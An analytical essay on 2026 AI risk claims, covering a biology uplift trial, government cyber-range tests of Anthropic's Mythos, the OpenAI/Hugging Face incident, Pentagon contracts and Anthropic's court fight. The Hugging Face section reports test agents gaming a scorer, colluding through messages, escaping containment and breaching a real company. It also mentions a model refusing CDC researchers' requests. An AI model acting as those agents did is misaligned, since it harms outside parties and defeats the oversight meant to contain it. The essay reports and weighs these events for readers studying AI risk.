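In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous questions, so participants could get more help from them than ordinary customers could.

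Participants had to measure tiny amounts of liquid, keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Growing the cells, joining the DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. Staff told participants what result they needed but not how to get it. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

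Only four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the separate tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 cases.

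Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly lowered beginners' chances or more than doubled them, but a much larger effect is unlikely. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 9 per cent.

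The trial doesn't prove that AI gives beginners no help. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few participants did that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. OpenAI had said that it couldn't rule out meaningful help, and that was still true after this trial, the largest public one of its kind.

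Some of the models in the trial had already worried their developers. The AI group had Claude Opus 4 throughout and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, which OpenAI had again rated High as a precaution. The trial is therefore a fair test of the precautionary claims of 2025, but a poor guide to the firmer claims of 2026, which concern later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The 2025 models often got DNA sequences wrong, for example, and the researchers note that newer systems with specialised biological training make far fewer such errors.

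The study made some things easier than they would be in a real attack and others harder. The researchers supplied the building, the equipment and the materials, simplified the DNA work and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into a single project. A real beginner would have to do all of that and then find a way to spread the result. But participants could work for only 156 hours, could not study at home and had just four hours of training in how to use AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

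The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. Critics who think the industry pays for alarming research have to explain why it helped fund a trial with this result. An obvious explanation is that companies selling chatbots to the public also benefit from evidence that their products are safe.

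### What an uplift of 1.4 would mean

Whether a number like 1.4 is frightening depends on what it multiplies:

expected successful attacks = people who try × chance that each succeeds without AI × uplift

Suppose 50 people try and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.05. An uplift of 1.4 raises it to 0.07, and an uplift of 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, raises it to 0.13. Even the smaller increase, 0.02, would be intolerable if a success killed five million people, though it would be small if a success killed five.

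The trial measured only the uplift. AI could also lead more people to try, and there is a hint of this in the trial, where people with AI began more of the tasks. Someone who would give up on the first evening without help may carry on for a month with an AI assistant, and that could matter more than a better success rate among people who would have tried anyway.

### How much of the skill is in the hands?

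Much of the disagreement about biological uplift concerns tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. For example, a cell biologist can see that a dish of cells is unhealthy before she can say why.

Developers and many biosecurity researchers were concerned partly because the models do extremely well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about why experiments go wrong. But beginners in the trial who could consult o3 did no better at the core sequence than those without it. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, don't know what to ask and don't notice bad answers. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, those using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew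 more convinced that it would have helped.

Tests of written plans have shown larger effects than laboratory tests, because a plan is easier to improve than laboratory skill. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone.

Some historical evidence supports the view that the practical barrier is high. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax. It had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks killed nobody.

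The trial also produced evidence that tacit skill is not a high barrier. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected, even though this task seemed to depend most on tacit skill. A skill that people can learn from videos in a few weeks will not keep many determined attackers out. Models can also look at photographs of an experiment and correct mistakes, and automated laboratories may eventually do some of the manual work.

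An attacker may already be an expert. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a microbiologist at an Army laboratory had sent them. Such a person already has the laboratory skills and might gain more than a beginner from a model that fills gaps in knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that experts also get more out of AI in general, since trained researchers have used it to speed up their work. Their trial therefore provides the least evidence about the people who would be most dangerous with AI's help, who are also the main concern of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Testing this directly, by having experts try to make a weapon with AI, would be unethical.

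### What British testers found about cyber offence

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, can test them in conditions much closer to a real attack. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and directs models to attack them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. AISI also set shorter exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

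AISI's main cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. On average, Mythos completed 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial machinery.

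A few weeks later Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the same model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, if the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still outscore the older by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance. Finishing "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement.

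AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving by tracking the length of task they can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and almost 6 times at the second. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they began a faster trend or were a one-off jump, and its tasks are now too easy to tell. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

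These results come from a government that had good reason to find out the truth and wasn't selling a product. They confirm the main part of Anthropic's warning, that a model can now carry out long attacks with little human help. But the simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it access to the network at the start, which real attackers have to gain themselves. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

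### Doubts about Mythos

That last finding led to some careless reporting. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* said the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI hadn't tested it on any. Quinn was more accurate in an article for the Scottish technology site Digit, writing that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat Anthropic described.

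A better reason for doubt is that other models could do many of the same things. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos solved more than 85 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level exercises, but that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and another OpenAI model scored about as well. Mythos was clearly ahead only on long attacks, and by AISI's second report GPT-5.5 had already matched the first version of Mythos on one of them, finishing "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

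A second company's model had now done what the first company said was possible, which is evidence against dismissing the announcement as hype. It also weakens the suggestion that a state needs Anthropic in particular. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated that models anyone can download were only a few months behind the most advanced models in cyber ability.

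AISI's simulations don't test Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Evidence for that has to come from the people who maintain the software, many of whom are partners in Project Glasswing. AISI says that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and The Decoder reports that XBOW, a security company, tested Mythos separately and confirmed its strength in analysing source code. The general claim that Mythos is good at finding flaws looks sound, but the number of serious flaws depends on who is counting and what they call serious.

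OpenAI also has a High threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Mythos was Anthropic's model, so it wasn't OpenAI's to rate, but on the public evidence it came much closer to meeting the criterion for vulnerabilities than the one for attacks on defended targets.

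### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, attacked a real company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research model that it didn't intend to release. It ran the test in an environment meant to have no internet connection, and it switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have to see everything the models could do.

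The test asked the agents to exploit flaws in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to score. They found flaws in a service meant only to supply them with software, used it to leave one another messages, and eventually reached the internet through it. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. They broke in between 11 and 13 July, using passwords that users had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

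OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted a short inquiry at OpenAI's offices for the evaluator METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' answers (quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). On either account, the agents were trying to get a better mark, and nobody told them to attack anyone.

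The incident was unusually large. METR counted about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The unreleased model did most of it, so the incident is better evidence of what developers' unreleased models could do than of what their customers could do at the time.

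Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called the attack a turning point and, in Toner (2026), the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, was calmer. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, he says the model didn't "go rogue" in the science-fiction sense, but he was struck that it treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal, without the respect a person would have shown.

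### Would ordinary security have stopped it?

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks people drew the wrong lesson. She told Bloomberg in September 2026 that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this well short of reaching Hugging Face's data," a comment the institute reproduces. In *Nature* that month, she called threats of AI wiping out humanity "fear-mongering".

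Marius Horatau, a security engineer, makes the same case in more detail in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). He argues that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another and then gave all of them access to a shared component with a network connection. Browser makers have long assumed that hostile code will sometimes escape from its compartment, so they add further barriers behind the first. He says OpenAI didn't design for such an escape, although it was testing a model trained to break into things. The security company Recorded Future likewise blames governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

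OpenAI's chronology supports them. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of the messages later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the shared service, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, and OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. It admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It learned of its agents' part in the attack a week after the attack ended.

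So Khlaaf is probably right that better engineering would have prevented this attack, but that doesn't show that the agents were weak. They found flaws that nobody had known about, so patching known flaws promptly wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI would have needed stronger isolation or someone willing to stop the test in June. Agents that can exploit weak security could also attack other organizations, and if a company with OpenAI's money and expertise left gaps in its security, a hospital or a water utility may well do the same.

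OpenAI goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The agents used passwords that were exposed on the internet, which isn't what most people mean by attacking a hardened environment. OpenAI also has an interest in describing the attack as a new kind of threat, because that makes its failure to contain the agents look less like negligence. It claims that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings customers use. That is reassuring, but the figure comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the incident.

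### From capable to catastrophic

A model can be very good at breaking into networks without being able to cause a catastrophe. Hugging Face lost some code and credentials, but nobody was injured. The most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate and disrupted shipping, drug production and hospitals. Russian military hackers carried it out without AI, and it fell far short of the mass deaths that some warnings describe.

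The abilities that AISI measured could produce something worse only if several conditions were met. The models would have to succeed against networks whose owners are monitoring them, which AISI hasn't yet tested. They would have to reach the machinery that runs power stations or water supplies and do lasting damage there, which "Cooling Tower" only simulates. Attackers would have to strike faster than owners could repair their systems. And somebody, or some group of agents, would have to set out to do it. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, isn't reassured by the last condition, because he thinks nobody can guarantee that such incidents won't recur or predict how serious they could become. He wants companies to slow down or pause, and wants the law to make them pay for the harm.

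Defenders have the same tools. Greg Brockman said an OpenAI product found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in another hour, according to Help Net Security. A power company can't repair its systems that quickly, because it has to test each change and may have to wait until it can shut equipment down. An attacker needs to find only one unfixed hole. The danger is therefore probably greatest after a new ability arrives and before owners catch up. Early access to a model is worth most during this period, both to an intelligence agency and to the people who maintain the software.

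The table sets each claim beside the best independent evidence for it.

| Claim | Best independent evidence | Verdict | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives beginners meaningful help in making a virus | Hong and colleagues' trial: 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without; uplift on a typical task about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | Some help likely and very large help unlikely, for mid-2025 models | February 2026; tests in summer 2025 |
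| Anthropic's 2026 models help with known biological weapons | The same trial, which used older models and only beginners | Plausible, but mainly the developer's judgement | 2026 |
| Mythos can carry out a long cyberattack by itself | AISI: 32-step attack finished in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 | True for small, weakly defended networks; open for well-defended ones | April and May 2026 |
| AI agents can attack a real company without instructions | METR's inquiry, alongside OpenAI's own report | True, with safeguards off and poor isolation | August 2026 |
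| AI cyberattacks could cause a catastrophe | AISI's simulations, which had no active defenders | Possible, not shown | May 2026 |

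## What the defence contracts show

If warnings of catastrophe helped developers sell to the state, the contracts should show some sign of it. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The public knew little about them beyond press releases until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments that the news site had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

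### Risk forecasting as a product

The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces, for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to give advice through scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict what dangers their own future products might pose.

The Pentagon said it wanted the developers' help because they had "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what was coming next in AI. It hoped their help would let it "avoid strategic surprise", a phrase military planners use for when a rival turns out to have something they hadn't prepared for, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik.

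This is the best document that critics of the warnings have. They claim that the warnings make a developer look indispensable for forecasting the danger or defending against it. Before the contracts appeared, they had mostly inferred this. In it, the buyer stated that the developers had a special skill in forecasting and ordered forecasts from them.

The documents show much less about why the four companies won the contracts. They record what the buyer ordered and on what terms, but nothing The Intercept reports from them explains how officials chose. A warning could have persuaded them, but so could a demonstration of a model summarising intelligence reports. The word "risk" in the clause is also broad. It would cover a forecast that next year's model will be easier to trick into leaking secrets as well as a forecast of an engineered plague. The Intercept doesn't describe any of the forecasts.

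The contracts also provided for an exchange of information, which may have been worth more to the companies than the money. The companies could receive test data for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return they would comment on those plans, report how well their models performed and project where the technology was heading. Google would also brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Some of the briefings would be classified. A company that knows what a large customer intends to buy, and has helped it decide, has an advantage over a rival that finds out later, so this privileged access is a form of state patronage, whatever led to it.

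Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the forecasting clause in comments to The Intercept, which the institute republished. She said the developers' forecasts had so far offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or extinction. In her view, a company that reports on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and letting it settle questions of life and death is a "subversion of democratic processes". She wanted independent assessors to do the work, and doubted that the companies were competent to do it because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests.

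She is right about the conflict of interest, though it doesn't always encourage exaggeration. A developer has a reason to exaggerate the power of next year's models, because the Pentagon may want to buy them, but it also has a reason to play down faults in the model it has already supplied. The Pentagon still needs the companies' forecasts, because only the developers know what they are training, but it needs somebody else to check them.

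### What the redactions hide

Later amendments expanded the work, but the government blacked out its descriptions of the added deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether forecasting became a larger part of what the Pentagon bought or was forgotten after the first draft. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which took its models onto classified networks, has a section on "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the government to release their classified agreements.

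The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports on a clause that apparently became public by accident. In one version of OpenAI's contract, the clause defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom turn down a request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. In the 27 February version, the heading above the clause remains, but the text below it is blacked out.

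Even as a draft, the clause shows what the Pentagon asked for. The most direct way for a developer to act on its own warnings is to have its model refuse dangerous requests, and the Pentagon wanted as few refusals as possible. That fits the critics' idea that when officials hear about a danger, they see it as a capability. It also fits an ordinary complaint from soldiers that a model is of little use to an army if it won't discuss weapons.

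### Four companies with the same ceiling

The four companies had spoken about catastrophe in different ways, and the Pentagon gave them the same maximum.

| Company | What its leaders had said by July 2025 | Maximum value | Classified networks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warned often, including about its own models | $200 million | Refused the Pentagon's terms |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, then spoke much less about extinction; the company's 2025 letter to the White House was mainly about China | $200 million | Agreed on 27 February |
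| Google | The head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement | $200 million | Agreed |
| xAI | Musk had warned about AI since 2014 and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause | $200 million | Agreed |

If the Pentagon had been paying for warnings, Anthropic should have had the largest contract, but it did not. Caution about products doesn't seem to have mattered much either. xAI got its contract in the same month that its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts.

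The equal ceilings are only weak evidence, however. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and the Pentagon may have chosen one round number for all four companies to save trouble or to avoid favouring a supplier. All four had warned of catastrophe, so the comparison lacks a company that had not. Critics can also argue that the warnings made the whole industry look strategic, so that even a company that said little would benefit from its competitors' warnings. This would explain why companies that talked about the risk differently got the same ceiling.

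Companies whose leaders play down the danger provide a better test. After its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon quickly made follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI for its classified networks. In May 2026 it announced a wider set of agreements for those networks that included Microsoft and Nvidia, whose chief executives, Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang, have both played down the danger. So a company didn't need to warn of catastrophe for the Pentagon to let it into its classified networks.

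This isn't a clean test either, because Microsoft has sold software to the armed forces for decades and Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI runs. Officials frightened by Anthropic's warnings could also have responded by buying from Microsoft. But a simpler explanation for all these purchases is that the Pentagon wanted AI regardless of the warnings. It had hired Google in 2017 to help analyse drone footage, six years before the extinction statement.

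### How Anthropic lost its place

Before the quarrel, Anthropic was an established supplier. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's rules were looser for military users than for the public, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a human decision to attack. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

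In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Amodei argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Its section on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

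Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without limits.

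Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own classified agreement the same day. It said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, though The Intercept judged that the terms ultimately allow whatever the government considers legal.

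Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they had been negotiating, but they never signed it.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin granted it a temporary order in March, but the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the label during the war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets "vital AI technology" in wartime. The two courts' final rulings also differed.

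| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion of a military system by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation and barred the government from enforcing it | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

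Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that although the courts ruled differently, the appeals majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. The majority thought the 2018 law it was ruling on didn't require one, and that it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that law required malice too.

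The majority relied partly on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had treated the incident as trivial because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She did not say what the researchers had asked. A disease agency is a likely place for a filter against biological weapons to block legitimate work. If that is what happened, a safeguard that followed from Anthropic's warnings later counted against the company in court.

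On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

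Neither side sounded ready to settle. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading and valued the company at almost $2 trillion, Michael said on television that it was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in Lin's account.

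### What was Anthropic punished for?

Defenders of the companies can say that the government punished the developer that warned most loudly. Lin's ruling supports the view that the company's speech mattered. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's records from before the dispute became public. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth mocked the company's "effective altruism", the philanthropic movement that produced many of the people who worry about AI catastrophe.

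But the speech that angered officials was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had little to do with engineered plagues or superintelligence. Lin cites Amodei's January essay, which discusses biological weapons at length, but the passages she quotes call for red lines against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A company that warns about mass surveillance by a democracy is describing its customer as the danger. A company that warns about bioterrorists is offering to help the state protect people, and Anthropic had given warnings of that kind for years while it obtained clearances and contracts.

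The other reading is that Anthropic had become so useful that the government would not let it set terms. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals majority found no connection between the designation and the company's advocacy on AI safety. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that Hegseth thought the military needed Claude. So does a *Wall Street Journal* report, cited in the Intercept article, that American forces used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after he had announced the ban. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a "mission-critical" supplier can't keep control over lawful military uses of its product.

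"Indispensable" is too strong a word, though. Hegseth had told Amodei that he could go elsewhere, and by 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A supplier that its customer can replace in about seven months is valuable but not unique. The two threats of 24 February also contradict each other, since a company can't sensibly be both essential to the military and too dangerous for it to use. Hegseth may have made them only to force a signature.

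The warnings and the two limits both long predated 2026, so neither can explain the timing alone. The new developments were Hegseth's demand in January and the public quarrel that followed. Anthropic's refusal explains well why the Pentagon would stop buying from the company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It doesn't explain well why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why a defence contractor couldn't use Claude for non-military work. Anger at public criticism explains those measures better. The appeals court was reviewing only the narrower order about the military's own supply chain, so it could be right about that order while Lin was right about the rest.

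The government's power to shut Anthropic out of federal and defence-contractor business mattered far more to the company than the 2025 contract did. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cost it "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026, at least twenty times as much. It gave that estimate to a court while asking for relief, but the loss would still far exceed the contract's annual value if the estimate were several times too high.

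In the appeal, the government's supporters used Anthropic's warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a Trump-aligned think tank had urged the judges not to rehear the case, pointing to the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Anthropic's doubts about its own product had already worked against it in a similar way. The company kept its limit on autonomous weapons because it thought Claude might make fatal mistakes. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later voted to keep it out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

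## How governments reacted to the warnings of 2026

The warnings of 2026 reached the president, legislators, regulators and foreign governments as well as the Pentagon. If the warnings work as advertisements, some of these audiences should have started treating AI as a security matter and favouring the companies that make it.

Besides patronage, governments' reactions included control and dismissal. Control means officials took something from a company, such as its secrecy or its freedom to release a model. Dismissal means they rejected the warning or did nothing about it. A company may ask to be controlled and even profit from it, so these categories depend on what officials did, not on who benefited.

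### From Mythos to the summer

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April is a fairly clean test of how governments react to a warning, because it came three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic gave the model to its partners in Project Glasswing and to the British government's testers at AISI. Britain's reaction was a mild form of control, since officials inspected the model with the company's consent.

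In Washington, the quarrel over the supply-chain label never cut off contact, and Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before the launch.

Legislators had many different worries about AI. On 16 April, members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on the subject. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes the discussion as turning "toward the existential". One member worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. His worry was similar to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, and the remedy would be a more obedient model.

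The administration's main response came on 2 June, when Trump signed an order suggesting that developers share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that he signed it in private and without notice, after notable opposition inside the administration. Mythos was probably one of several causes of the order.

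The companies also hoped the order would help persuade Congress to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and Sam Altman toured the Capitol the next day to promote OpenAI's own blueprint. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the order "didn't achieve what a lot of companies were hoping for". When a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass anything that year, she answered, "It's June." The Trump administration already wanted to remove state AI laws, but by December lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override them. If the warnings had given developers unusual influence, relief from state laws should have been one of the first results.

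Later in June the White House used export controls against Anthropic over the weaknesses in Fable, and the company withdrew both Fable and Mythos. This was the government's harshest use of control that year outside the Pentagon dispute.

According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the White House said on 15 July that it would formally bring AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities. This was closer to what the critics predict. It gave the developers a recognised place in defending essential services, which fits the argument that warnings make a company look indispensable. OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face can't explain the decision, because it came about five days later. The benefit to the companies was modest, since they got a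 place in the group and some information but had to share information in return.

### Congress after Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic after four months there. Several current employees publicly agreed with his warning that AI could kill everyone. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes dozens of members of Congress calling within days for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session.

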